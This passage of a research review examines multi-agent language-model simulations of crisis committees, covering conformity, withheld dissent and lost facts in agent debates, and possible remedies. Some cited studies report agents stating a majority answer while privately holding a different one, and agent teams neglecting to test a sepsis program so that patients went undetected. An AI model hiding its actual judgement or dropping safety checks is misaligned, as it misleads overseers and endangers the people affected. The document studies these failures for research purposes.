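Historical crises are useful test cases because the real governments' actions are known. In *From Script to Stage*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the Cuban missile crisis to test a system that designs social simulations automatically. GPT-4o drafts several plans for an experiment, GPT-5 mini checks them, and the system creates the agents the chosen plan calls for. The simulated crisis lasts thirteen days and advances one day at a time, with the researchers introducing historical events as it unfolds.

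In October 1962, Kennedy relied on advisers known as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. They weighed air strikes against a naval blockade and recommended the blockade. The simulation has no such group, so it has no advisers who could disagree. The request that started it was for only two agents, the United States and the Soviet Union, "for simplicity". ExComm appears in the list of historical events that the researchers used to check the results, but no agent plays any of its members.

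The simulation represents what Kennedy's advisers might have contributed with only a few settings between 0 and 1. The plan's historical version gives the American leader a risk tolerance of 0.5 and a hostility of 0.3, and sets domestic political pressure at 0.6. A value like 0.5 could represent a moderate president or a committee split evenly between bombing and waiting, and the simulation does not distinguish between them.

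The simulated crisis ended in peace with continuing tension, as the real one did. Guo and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how closely the agents' decisions resembled the historical ones, and the score was 72.5. An older program that compares the meaning of sentences gave 53.5. The peaceful ending is weak evidence of realism, because models learn from text that includes many accounts of how the crisis ended.

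The similarity scores are not very informative either. In a second version, the researchers made Kennedy take a hard line throughout. Small-scale fighting broke out between 23 and 24 October, and the simulation ended in a limited conflict. Yet the scores fell only to 66.3 and 50.9, so a simulation in which the superpowers exchanged fire was scored as almost as faithful to history as one in which they did not.

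A harder American line therefore led to fighting in this simulation and to a Chinese retreat at George Mason. The crises, models and opponents all differed, so neither result supports a general rule. But the contrast suggests that a team's aggressiveness is a poor proxy for escalation. The simulated Kennedy was hawkish only because the researchers fixed that stance in advance. The real Kennedy heard the case for air strikes from his advisers, and when the Soviets shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba on 27 October, he held off even though the military advised retaliation. A simulation with two agents has no one to give that advice or argue against it.

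## Replaying recorded human discussions with model agents

The George Mason game compared one human committee with one simulated committee, so nobody can tell how typical either was. Replays avoid this problem by starting from recordings of many human groups. The researcher takes a group whose members each wrote down an answer before and after talking, and creates one agent per member. Each agent receives its member's opening answer, and the agents then hold their own discussion. Both groups start from the same positions, so the researcher can compare their final answers.

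Nobody appears to have replayed a national security committee this way. The most thorough replay so far uses a logic puzzle.

### Four cards

The puzzle comes from the psychologist Peter Wason. A player sees four cards showing, for example, A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The player must decide which cards need to be turned over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

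The answer is A and 7, because an odd number on the back of the A or a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule. People often choose A and 4, the two cards the rule seems to mention. But nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule, which allows a consonant to have an even number.

For *DeliData*, Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2021) recorded 500 small groups solving this puzzle in an online chat. Nearly all the players were crowd workers. They answered alone, talked for a suggested five to seven minutes, and then each submitted a revised answer, without having to agree. Each earned two dollars, plus one more if their own answer was right. The share of correct answers rose from 11 percent before the discussion to 33 percent after it. In 44 percent of the groups that found the correct answer, no member had started with it, so these discussions could change people's minds.

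### One agent for each player

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) replayed 100 of these groups. Shao used the other 400 to choose settings under which agent groups improved about as often as human ones, and registered the main analysis plan before running the final 100. The agents ran on DeepSeek-v4-flash in both an ordinary chat mode and a reasoning mode.

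Current models solve the puzzle far more often than people do, so agents free to solve it would have brought in knowledge the human players lacked. Shao therefore told each agent to reason from its assigned answer and defend it, and repeated that answer to the agent at every turn. The agents saw the cards and the rule, but learned the others' answers only from the chat. On each turn they could write a short message or pass. The discussion ended when they had settled on the same answer for two rounds, when everyone passed, or after 25 messages. Each agent then had to give a final answer. Shao ran every group three times in each mode.

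The fairest comparison covers the 45 groups in which every human player spoke. Only one of these groups was unanimous at the start. Groups reached full consensus, meaning that all members gave the same final answer, right or wrong, in 51.1 percent of the human discussions, 85.2 percent of the chat-mode replays and 95.6 percent of the reasoning-mode replays. The replay rates are 34 and 44 percentage points higher than the human rate, with margins of error of about plus or minus 15 points.

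### Silent members and the scoring rule

The human consensus figure depends heavily on how the researcher treats players who say nothing. About a fifth of the human players never posted a message, and 55 of the 100 groups had at least one such player. Suppose three members of a group of four agree on A and 7 after a discussion, while the fourth selected A and 4 at the start and never posted. The group has failed to reach consensus if the researcher counts the fourth member's initial selection as a final answer, but it is unanimous if the researcher counts only the people who spoke.

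| How the researcher scores the human groups | Groups | Full consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Carry forward each member's last recorded selection | 100 | 24.0% |
| Count only answers that members actually submitted | 98 | 52.0% |
| Count only members who posted a message | 100 | 57.0% |
| Include only groups in which everyone posted | 45 | 51.1% |

All four rows describe the same recordings. Under the first rule, the default in the data, the consensus rate was 62 points higher for chat agents than for people, and 72 points higher for reasoning agents. Each gap is about 28 points smaller in the 45 groups where everyone spoke. Reporting only the results under the first rule would greatly exaggerate how much more often the agents agreed.

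The agents could pass but rarely did, and only 0.2 percent of them never posted, compared with 20 percent of the people. Such frequent posting is unrealistic, and it may also have increased agreement, because an agent that states its answer at nearly every turn gives the others a chance to challenge it.

Shao planned to compare all 100 groups and chose the 45 only after seeing the results. The change made the effect smaller, which reduces the usual concern that a researcher picked the subset with the most attractive result. The comparison based on submitted answers also gave gaps of 34 and 44 points, although the two comparisons share many groups. The 45 groups averaged 3.2 members, compared with 3.9 overall, so the gap might differ in larger groups.

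Shao also replayed the 100 groups with Qwen3-14B, a smaller model from another developer, and 65.7 percent of its groups reached consensus. This figure covers all the groups, so the comparable human figure is 24 percent, not 51.1 percent. The gap of 42 points is smaller than DeepSeek's gaps of 62 and 72 points. Qwen's groups agreed on a wrong answer more often than on the right one.

### Three changes to the replay

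The agents' consensus might have come from the way Shao set up the discussions. For example, stopping a discussion once everyone agrees prevents anyone from changing their mind later. The consensus might also have come from the model's training data, since the puzzle is famous. Shao tested both possibilities on all 100 groups and also ran a version in which the agents could not read each other's messages. The table splits the groups that reached consensus by whether their shared answer was right.

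| | Chat: agreed on right answer | Chat: agreed on wrong answer | Reasoning: agreed on right answer | Reasoning: agreed on wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original replay | 54.0% | 32.0% | 84.0% | 12.0% |
| No early stopping | 55.0% | 32.0% | 88.3% | 11.7% |
| Reworded puzzle | 36.7% | 43.3% | 24.7% | 74.0% |
| No early stopping, messages hidden | 26.3% | 4.7% | 91.0% | 0% |

Removing the early stop barely changed total consensus in chat mode (86 to 87 percent) but raised it from 96 to 100 percent in reasoning mode.

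The reworded puzzle replaced the letters and numbers with the words "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle" but kept the same logic. Reasoning groups still agreed almost every time, but 74 percent of all groups now agreed on a wrong answer. Their accuracy on the original puzzle may therefore have come partly from familiarity with it. The reworded rule is also less natural, which could have confused the model. Whatever caused the errors, the agents agreed just as readily when they were wrong, so researchers could not have relied on unanimity as a sign of a good decision.

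### Conformity or a shared starting point

Agents can become unanimous because they influence each other, or because they all run on the same model and each reaches the same answer independently. The final votes look identical in both cases, so the replay with hidden messages is the most informative of the three.

In chat mode, hiding the agents' messages from each other cut consensus from 87 to 31 percent, so most of the agreement depended on those messages. Some of this was probably conformity, but agents can also change their answers because another agent has made a good argument. Of the 56 percentage points that the messages added, about 29 were agreement on the right answer and 27 on a wrong one. When chat agents changed their answers, 55 percent of the changes were to the correct cards and 41 percent were to the majority's answer, with some changes counting as both.

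In reasoning mode, 91 percent of groups agreed even though no agent could see what the others had written. The agents had started with different, mostly wrong answers, and agreed because they solved the puzzle. In the original replay, only 17 percent of reasoning agents kept their assigned answer throughout, despite being told to defend it. When agents could see the others' messages, every group agreed, but slightly fewer groups agreed on the right answer and 12 percent now agreed on a wrong one.

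The same model produced similar consensus in its two modes, but in largely different ways. Agreement among the reasoning agents is little better evidence than a single answer from the model, because their answers are not independent. Agreement among the chat agents does reflect a discussion between them, though not necessarily a sound one.

The strength of a shared starting point also varies between models. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had groups of three agents diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms. They then tried to predict how the agents' opinions would change, with and without assuming that each agent had a hidden belief it kept returning to, whatever its neighbour said. The assumption greatly improved predictions of new discussions for Llama-3.1-70B, made little difference on average for Qwen3-32B, and made predictions worse for gpt-oss-20b.

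Shao did not run the reworded puzzle with the messages hidden, so it is unclear whether the reasoning agents each made the same mistake independently or talked one another into it. The difference matters for simulating advisers. More independent voices might prevent agents from talking one another into a mistake, but a mistake that each agent makes independently would call for a different model or different information.

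### When there is no right answer

The puzzle may encourage agreement because it has a solution that agents can find. In a supplementary note, Shao therefore replayed a discussion that had no such solution. In it, 20 students in Japan, split into five groups, discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. Eight of the students had job-hunting experience and twelve did not. The distance between the average opinions of these two sets of students on five rating questions fell from 2.59 before they had read about the topic to 0.60 after the discussion.

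The agents narrowed the gap between the two sides much less than the students had. When they weren't reminded of their opening opinions, they narrowed it only about a third as much. This was the opposite of their error on the puzzle, where they had agreed too much.

Given this result, the puzzle study can't support a general claim that model groups always agree more than people. But the result doesn't establish that they agree less on questions of opinion, because there were only 20 students and one run per setting, and agents that did receive reminders closed 64 percent of the distance. The two studies also used different measures, and two sides can move closer on average without any group reaching consensus. Shao processed the students' text with a model on a local computer to protect their privacy, so the studies may have differed in model as well as task.

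A much larger set of recordings gave the opposite result. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 697 groups of four Americans discussing 107 contested statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified." They then gave each agent one person's demographic details and opening opinion. After discussion, the standard deviation of private opinions within a group, measured on a six-point scale, fell by 0.10 among humans and by 0.34 among agents running on Llama-3.1-8B. The agents also moved towards their partners' opinions more readily than people did. After further training on the human conversations, the agents' standard deviation fell by 0.06. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, but this is still far more evidence than five classroom groups.

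Replays can also fail in ways that a consensus rate does not measure. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens debated whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* reports a replay with 498 agents, each based on the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real respondents, in groups of six. Among panellists who chose a side, support for finishing the reactors went from 59.3 to 59.2 percent during the three-day session. Among the agents, it shifted by up to 18 points, and all six models, including GPT-6-sol, ended with a majority against. The results were similar when the agents could not read each other's messages, which again suggests that most of the outcome came from the models rather than the discussion.

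Those agents also did not simply follow their peers. When the researchers varied the label on the same counterargument, fewer agents switched sides if it was attributed to another participant than if it had no source, and between 81 and 93 percent switched if it was presented as something they had just said themselves. In that study's policy debates, a one-line reminder of their own position also kept most agents from switching, whereas reminders at every turn did not reduce consensus on the card puzzle. This is presumably because a model will keep a policy preference it has been given but will drop a puzzle answer it can tell is wrong.

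The distance between agents' starting positions also matters, because agents that already agree have little room to converge. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) had groups of five agents discuss twelve topics from real citizens' assemblies. In the main experiment, the agents were not given the positions of real participants, and their opinions started only about a third as far apart as people's. During the discussion, people moved closer together and the agents drifted slightly apart. That could count as under-convergence, but the agents still ended much closer together than the people did.

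### From a card puzzle to a crisis committee

A simulation of a Deputies Committee can use Shao's controls unchanged. If six adviser agents in the Varnia crisis all recommend sending the destroyer, but each would have done so without reading the others' messages, the unanimous vote adds little to a single direct decision. The same test would be useful for the Stanford committees that all chose to return fire only, since the reworded puzzle suggests that a shared model can cause agents to agree even on a wrong answer.

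The scoring problem also applies to simulations, which must have a rule for counting an adviser who says nothing. The Principals Committee's voting rules do not count silence as agreement. A simulation that takes the chair's closing summary as the committee's view uses a much looser rule and will record more agreement.

The size of the gap does not carry over to crisis committees. Their questions rarely have a demonstrably right answer that everyone can agree on, and their members often hold different information, whereas the puzzle players all saw the same four cards. The players were also strangers who had no rank or institution behind them and a dollar at stake. A deputy secretary may hold out because the department would bear the consequences of a decision, or give way because the President's preference is already known. These pressures could make human committees more or less unanimous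 than the puzzle groups. A committee also has to send up one recommendation, while each player could submit a separate answer, so the number of objections that remain after the meeting would be a better measure than full consensus.

Researchers can build rank and stakes into a simulation. In *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025), agents play real participants in an experiment where an elected leader's answers determine everyone's bonus, but Shao notes that the study does not simulate the group's conversation. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025) simulates the July 2025 meeting of the committee that sets American interest rates, using agents based on its members. Their later presentation, *Synthetic FOMC* (2026), reports that hardly any agent dissented under normal conditions, whereas two governors dissented at the real meeting. When the researchers added political pressure that weakened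 the chair's authority, dissent appeared in 88 percent of runs, but the average interest rate fell only from 4.42 to 4.38 percent. The institutional setting can therefore change how much a simulated committee disagrees with little effect on its decision.

To replay a crisis committee's discussion with agents, researchers would need a record of each member's position before the discussion. The Stanford teams' joint forms do not record individual positions, but individual forms like those at George Mason would. With such records from twenty or thirty expert committees, researchers could give each agent one member's recommendation and private information, then run the meeting both with and without letting the agents see each other's messages. They could then compare the objections that remained at the end, and the orders, with those of the human committee.

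## Why groups of model agents agree, and what restores disagreement

Shao's replays showed that agents can end up unanimous because they influence one another or because each would have reached the same answer alone. Other studies from 2026 examine groups of separate agents to find out when each of these happens. The agents in these studies check computer code, answer exam questions, judge moral disputes, compare job candidates and review bank transfers, and none of the tasks is military. Most of the tasks have a correct answer, which a crisis rarely does.

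The studies suggest three causes of agreement. Agents may share the same leanings, most obviously when one model plays every role. They may defer to what their peers seem to think. Their discussion may also keep returning to what everyone already knows, so no agent encounters a reason to disagree. All three causes can produce transcripts that look the same, but a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

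### Shared leanings

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven companies judge whether each of 600 pieces of code was correct. The judges included GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They first voted without seeing each other's verdicts. In each of three further rounds, every judge read the other six verdicts, with a short excerpt of the reasoning behind each, and voted again. After the first of these rounds, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 percent, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point.

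Shu then varied what the judges saw before their second vote.

| What the judges saw | Share of the rise in unanimity that this reproduced |
|---|---|
| Nothing from their peers, only a request to look again | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 69% |
| Peers' real verdicts without reasons | 91.5% |
| Peers' real verdicts with reasons | 100% |

Most of the rise in unanimity did not depend on contact between the judges. The share due to a second look overlaps with the share due to seeing other judges' verdicts, because the same judge might change its vote in either case. Full debate, which added the judges' arguments, raised unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points more than showing the verdicts alone.

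Shao's groups with hidden messages remain the clearest evidence that using a single model for every role can by itself produce agreement. Shu's result suggests that even different models share many leanings, perhaps because companies train them on much the same text. But that result covers the easier cases, because Shu had to drop about half the pieces of code when a judge's answer was unreadable in at least one round, and the judges had disagreed more about those pieces.

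An agent may also change its answer without being influenced by its peers. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, asked five GPT-4o agents to reconsider their answers to exam questions on which they had disagreed. The agents changed their answers 37 percent of the time without seeing any peer's answer. When they did see their peers' answers, they switched to one of them in 29 percent of the cases where they had kept their own answer on reconsideration. The rate of change without seeing peers' answers was 12 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74 percent for Qwen3-Plus, so a researcher who counts how often simulated advisers change position needs a separate baseline for each model.

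### Deference to peers

The random verdicts shown to judges in Shu's experiment carried no information about the code, which isolates deference from any response to evidence, yet 89.5 percent of changed votes moved to whichever majority the judges had seen.

Agents can defer to colleagues even when nobody has stated a verdict. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 480 workplace decisions in areas like financial compliance, hiring and patient privacy. In one, a bank officer reviews a $5 million transfer for a new client whose explanation of its complicated route is vague, and the right decision is to send the case for further review. Four agents running on the same model each decided alone whether to proceed, block or defer. They then read comments, supposedly from colleagues, that hinted at a wrong decision without recommending it. The researchers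 had prepared these comments in advance, so the agents never talked to each other. This table gives the share of correct decisions for four of the models.

| Model | Alone | After hints | After neutral comments | After explicit recommendations | After seeing the others' private decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 77.6% | 61.2% | 75.2% | 65.5% | 78.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 73.1% | 42.1% | 77.1% | 49.0% | 72.5% |
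| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.0% | 29.2% | 72.8% | 26.1% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 59.8% | 57.2% | 34.6% | 56.1% |

The hints lowered accuracy for all nine models. In 47 percent of the scenarios with Qwen-2.5-7B, at least three of the four agents were right when they answered alone, but at most one was right after reading the hints. The agents agreed publicly, but their private decisions contradicted that agreement.

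Sheshanarayana and colleagues also asked the agents what the others had privately decided, and the agents were wrong 56 to 77 percent of the time, depending on the model. The comparison between models does not support the idea that agents gave in because they misjudged their peers. Qwen-2.5-7B misjudged its peers least often, yet it gave in most often, and much more than Gemini-3.5-Flash, which misjudged them most often.

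An agent that gives in to the majority may also retain something of its own answer. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the internal activity of agents that stated the majority's wrong answer still contained a trace of the intermediate fact that leads to the right one. This trace does not show that the agents believed the right answer, because a model can work out the fact again from the question.

### Objections that agents do not voice

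*Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the difference between agents' public and private answers. Teams of five agents chose between two job candidates over three rounds. As in the Varnia committee, the shared facts favoured the weaker candidate and the agents' combined private facts favoured the stronger one. In each round, an agent made a public recommendation and could share one private note. The researchers also asked the agent separately for its private choice, telling it that nobody on the panel would see the reply. They ran nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

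They describe such a team with three rates. The withholding rate, *c*, is how often an agent whose private answer conflicts with the visible majority publicly sides with that majority. The internalisation rate, *a*, is how often such an agent also adopts the majority's answer in private. The net correction rate, *γ*, is how much more often agents facing disagreement move from wrong to right than from right to wrong. If nearly everyone starts out wrong, each round multiplies the number of agents who are right by

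1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*

The correct minority grows if this factor is above 1, which requires *c* to be below *γ* ÷ (*γ* + *a*). If *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, the threshold is 0.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.55. When agents side with the majority half the time (*c* = 0.5), the factor is 1 − 0.25 + 0.30 = 1.05, and the minority slowly wins the others over. At 60 percent, the factor is 1 − 0.30 + 0.24 = 0.94, and the minority eventually disappears.

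The formula assumes a very large group and only two options, so it is at best a rough guide to six advisers. But the teams tested mostly followed the predicted pattern. The further a team's withholding rate exceeded its threshold, the less discussion improved on the opening vote. The researchers also set the withholding rate for four models. When agents always sided with the majority, almost all the benefit of discussion disappeared. When they never did, only the teams running on GPT-4o-mini improved, because the other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private.

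The term "withholding" is slightly misleading because the measure compares an agent's public answer with its private answer from the previous round, so it also counts agents that have changed their minds. An agent is withholding an objection only if its current private answer still differs from its public one.

Recent models that reason before they answer withheld less disagreement than GPT-4o-mini, but they more readily adopted the majority's answer in private. When the researchers switched the reasoning off, the models did this less and the teams gained more from discussion. A reasoning adviser may therefore stay silent because it no longer disagrees, in which case telling it to speak up would not help.

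### Facts that disappear from the discussion

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tracked individual facts through discussions of 710 moral disputes from Reddit and 1,044 news stories. GPT-5 split the background of each case into short factual statements and marked a statement as critical if omitting it could change the judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and an opening position, yes or no. Groups running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 then discussed the case for three rounds. Before the discussion, nearly every critical fact appeared in at least one agent's statement. By the third round, between 22 and 72 percent of these facts had disappeared from every agent's output, depending on the model, the subject and who could read whose messages.

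An agent may leave a fact out of a reply without having lost it, just as people repeat themselves less as a meeting goes on. Wan and colleagues therefore ran a control in which agents restated their views three times without reading anyone else's. In this control, GPT-4.1 agents dropped 19 percent of the critical facts in the news stories, compared with 68 percent when they all read each other's messages, so the conversation caused most of the loss.

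The facts that survived tended to be more general. In the Varnia committee, "the foreign minister has offered to release the crew within two days" might become "diplomatic channels remain open". Nobody would dispute the vaguer statement, but it would not stop a raid.

The agents' positions converged as the facts disappeared. Wan and colleagues measured disagreement with entropy. For six advisers choosing between two options, entropy is 1 bit for an even split, 0.65 for five against one, and 0 for unanimity. It fell with each round in GPT-4.1's groups. Agents with a stubborn persona stayed much more divided but lost about as many facts, so lost facts and lost disagreement do not always go together. The agents' shared leanings also contributed to the outcome. In 59 to 76 percent of cases, the majority's final position matched the model's own direct answer, compared with about half expected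 from guessing on a yes-or-no question.

When a group loses facts, it can get a decision wrong that a single model would have got right. Wan and colleagues selected uncontroversial moral cases that one model had judged correctly when given all the facts. Groups discussing the same cases got 19 percent of them wrong.

The experiment by Mansuri and colleagues adds a reason why facts may never come up. The reasoning models tended to share notes that supported their own recommendation and keep contrary ones private, much as students in Stasser and Titus's experiments held back reasons against their favourite. Teams of GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared enough evidence more often and gained more from discussion. Both studies measure which information goes unmentioned, so they offer only indirect evidence that agents spend the discussion on what everyone already knows.

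### What failed debates have in common

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 3,211 debates on subjects including medicine, finance, coding and ethics, all of which ended in a wrong answer. The agents ran on open-weight models ranging in size from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. A language model labelled the errors in each debate, and its labels mostly agreed with those of human annotators on a sample of 200.

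Agents made reasoning mistakes in 35 percent of failed debates and 35 percent of 500 successful ones. In the failed debates, however, they more often went on to agree prematurely (71 percent, compared with 20 percent of successful debates) and to persist in a wrong reading of the question (60 percent, compared with 8 percent).

Groups in these records reached premature consensus in several ways. Some settled on an answer before checking the evidence for it. In others, the majority switched answers as agents followed each other's latest move. Some groups ignored a member who had the right answer. Across all the subjects that Pitre and colleagues compared, an initially correct minority changed the outcome in 6 percent of debates and lost in 14 percent. On ethical questions, the figures were 2 and 29 percent.

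Errors of this kind became more common in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers, which is also when Shu's judges converged. Groups that had agreed too early were 1.6 times as likely as comparable groups to ignore a later correction. These are associations, and "premature" is partly a judgement made in hindsight, because a group that quickly agrees on the right answer just looks efficient. However, the labelling model did not know how the successful debates had ended.

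Pitre and colleagues also compared setups that differed in only one respect. Neither giving agents explicit roles nor increasing the team from three members to seven had a detectable effect on how often they failed. Appointing a moderator stopped some groups from going back and forth but did not reduce the overall failure rate.

Differences between roles can also fade as agents talk. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), a study of hospital management, agents in three roles rated options clearly differently in all 12 comparisons before they talked. After they exchanged ratings, the difference remained clear in three comparisons, and after they exchanged arguments, it remained clear in one and reversed in several. The role descriptions stayed in the agents' prompts throughout. In a wargame, agents playing a vice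 chairman and a diplomat may therefore start out sounding different but not stay different for long.

### Problems that nobody owns

An agent may also see a problem and leave it to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this in five Claude models. In the main task, a single agent or a team wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The instructions were to detect at least 95 percent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because detecting 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

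Each team had a manager, who divided the work, and eight programmers, who could not message one another. The strongest model, Mythos Preview, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower as a team than as a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. How a model behaves alone, or in one kind of team, is evidently a poor guide to how it will behave in another kind of team.

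The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member to assume a problem is someone else's job. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. Averaged over the models, single agents' detection rate was 24 points higher than teams', but the difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

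These teams were dividing up a job, not deliberating. But a Deputies Committee also divides up a problem by department. The GPT-4 committee at Stanford may have recommended conflicting firing orders for a similar reason, since each order came from a different adviser.

### How well the remedies work

Recording each agent's answer before discussion preserves disagreement that discussion would erase. In Shu's experiment, a panel of agents judged code, first in a blind vote and then in rounds of debate. At the blind vote, members dissented on two thirds of the panel's wrong verdicts, but by the third round every wrong verdict was unanimous. Shu also replaced one judge's vote with the result of a partial test of the code. This corrected the panel's decision in only 8 of 2,037 substitutions before the debate, and in none after a single round of discussion.

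Showing agents the private answers also brought accuracy back to about its original level for most of the models that Sheshanarayana and colleagues tested, though not for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of this recovery may simply be deference to better votes, since most of the private decisions were right. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, found a similar benefit when agents drew on a shared memory containing contradictory facts. Passing the contradictions on to the agents, instead of choosing one fact for them, raised their score by 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 and cut the number of planted falsehoods that misled them from 22 to 7 out of 122.

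**Information split between roles.** Private facts help most when they are decisive. Mansuri and colleagues found that agents withheld the least information on HiddenBench, a benchmark where each private clue rules out one wrong option, and discussion there improved accuracy a great deal. Agents withheld the most on a medical benchmark, where discussion helped little. Most of its private clues were neutral, and even the crucial one was weak compared with the shared description. New information from outside the group can help even more. When Pitre and colleagues let agents look up documents, the failure rate on two sets of factual questions fell from 75 to 36 percent.

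The evidence that putting different models in different seats restores disagreement is fairly weak. Shu's seven judges came from seven companies and still converged almost completely. In the study by Wan and colleagues, groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60 percent of the critical facts, while groups that mixed three GPT models kept 36 percent. But fully connected groups that used a single model kept 32 percent with GPT-4.1, 65 percent with Gemini 3 and 72 percent with Qwen 3.5, an average of 56 percent. The mixed groups may have done well mainly because two of their three models were good at keeping facts.

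Agents say they disagree more often when a committee mixes models. Under hostile instructions, 44 percent of replies in Qian's mixed committees reported mild disagreement, compared with 12 percent when all members ran on the same model. But most of the additional disagreement did not lead members to change their choices. In the two-person committees, members changed their chosen option after only about 5 percent of turns with mixed models and 4 percent with a single model.

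Assigning one agent to object can help the others resist a majority. In *Not Just RLHF* (2026), agents facing three peers who all gave the same wrong answer adopted it 76 percent of the time in one message format. The rate fell to 5 percent when one of the three gave the right answer instead, and to 21 percent when all three stayed wrong but a fourth peer gave the right answer. The agents seem to have responded mainly to the disagreement itself, since stating the right answer without an argument had 80 to 90 percent of the effect. In two of the three message formats, a badly argued objection helped less than one with no argument.

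An objector's influence is a problem when the objector is wrong. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes groups in which one agent had received false information. This agent was not unusually persuasive, but it won over some of its peers because it disagreed with them more often than the others did. On ethical questions, debate in these groups was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate than a majority vote among agents with the same information.

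Telling agents to think for themselves is also unreliable. Mansuri and colleagues told some teams that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement", which reduced withholding and increased the benefit of discussion. Hao and colleagues gave a similar instruction to the agents most likely to follow their peers. Those agents adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so their accuracy did not detectably change. The instruction made them less deferential without helping them tell good objections from bad ones. Wan and colleagues found the same weakness in a stubborn persona, which kept agents disagreeing but did not keep their facts in the discussion.

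**Voting in place of consensus.** *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) reports that most agent groups decide by majority vote, by consensus, or through a judge. Voting often does as well as discussion. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, a majority vote on 4,900 exam questions was right 76.2 percent of the time before any exchange and 77.4 percent after the agents reconsidered the disputed questions, whether alone or after reading their peers' reasoning. Reading the reasoning used 57 percent more text.

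A vote cannot combine facts that different members hold, though. In the hiring task, an early vote would usually have chosen the weaker candidate. Voting also does not correct leanings that the members share.

**Someone responsible for safety.** In the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues told the manager to make one of the eight programmers responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change anyone's work. Averaged over the models, these teams' sepsis detection rate was 26 points higher than that of ordinary teams, matching single agents. Adding a written statement of the safety requirements increased the gain to 32 points. The statement alone raised detection by 15 points, apparently by making each programmer more cautious, since the teams did not test more.

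Less specific measures did much worse. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some of the stronger models. In a separate task, teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' ethics score above the single agent's. The safety lead had both responsibility and authority, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

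### Six seats in a crisis

These studies did not test their remedies in a wargame, so it is an inference that they would work in a crisis committee. The table shows how a researcher might apply them to six advisers discussing the seized ship in the Varnia crisis.

| Remedy | What the researcher would do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private answers | Have each adviser choose a response and give a reason before reading any message, and send all six choices to the President with the recommendation | All six may share the model's leaning |
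| Split information | Give only the Deputy Secretary of State the foreign minister's offer, and check whether the final recommendation mentions it | The adviser may keep the offer back, or the others may reduce it to a generality |
| Different models | Use several models and rotate them between seats from game to game | Without rotation, a bold model playing the vice chairman would make the military look bold |
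| An objector | Give one adviser real evidence for waiting instead of an order to disagree | The others may follow the objector even if the evidence is false |
| Voting | Record the votes and every unanswered objection instead of relying on the chair's summary | An early vote would favour the raid, because nobody has heard the private facts |
| Responsibility for safety | Make one adviser check the whole plan for ways it could start a war, with the power to send it back | The committee may become more cautious than a real one |

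The last two rows matter most in a study of escalation. A vote taken before the advisers share their facts would make the simulated committee look hawkish, and a safety lead would probably make it look restrained. Either effect would come from the procedure. In the laboratory studies, a remedy succeeds if it makes agents more accurate or safer, but a researcher simulating a Deputies Committee wants advisers who behave like the real ones, even when the real ones would miss the danger.

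Private answers are therefore the best place to start. If the researcher collects them before the discussion and doesn't show them to the other advisers, they need not alter the discussion, and they show how much the advisers disagreed beforehand. If all six advisers choose the destroyer before anyone speaks, there is little disagreement for a better discussion procedure to preserve, and the researcher should change the models or the information first.

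## Simulated advisers in government wargaming tools, and what experts say they can be used for

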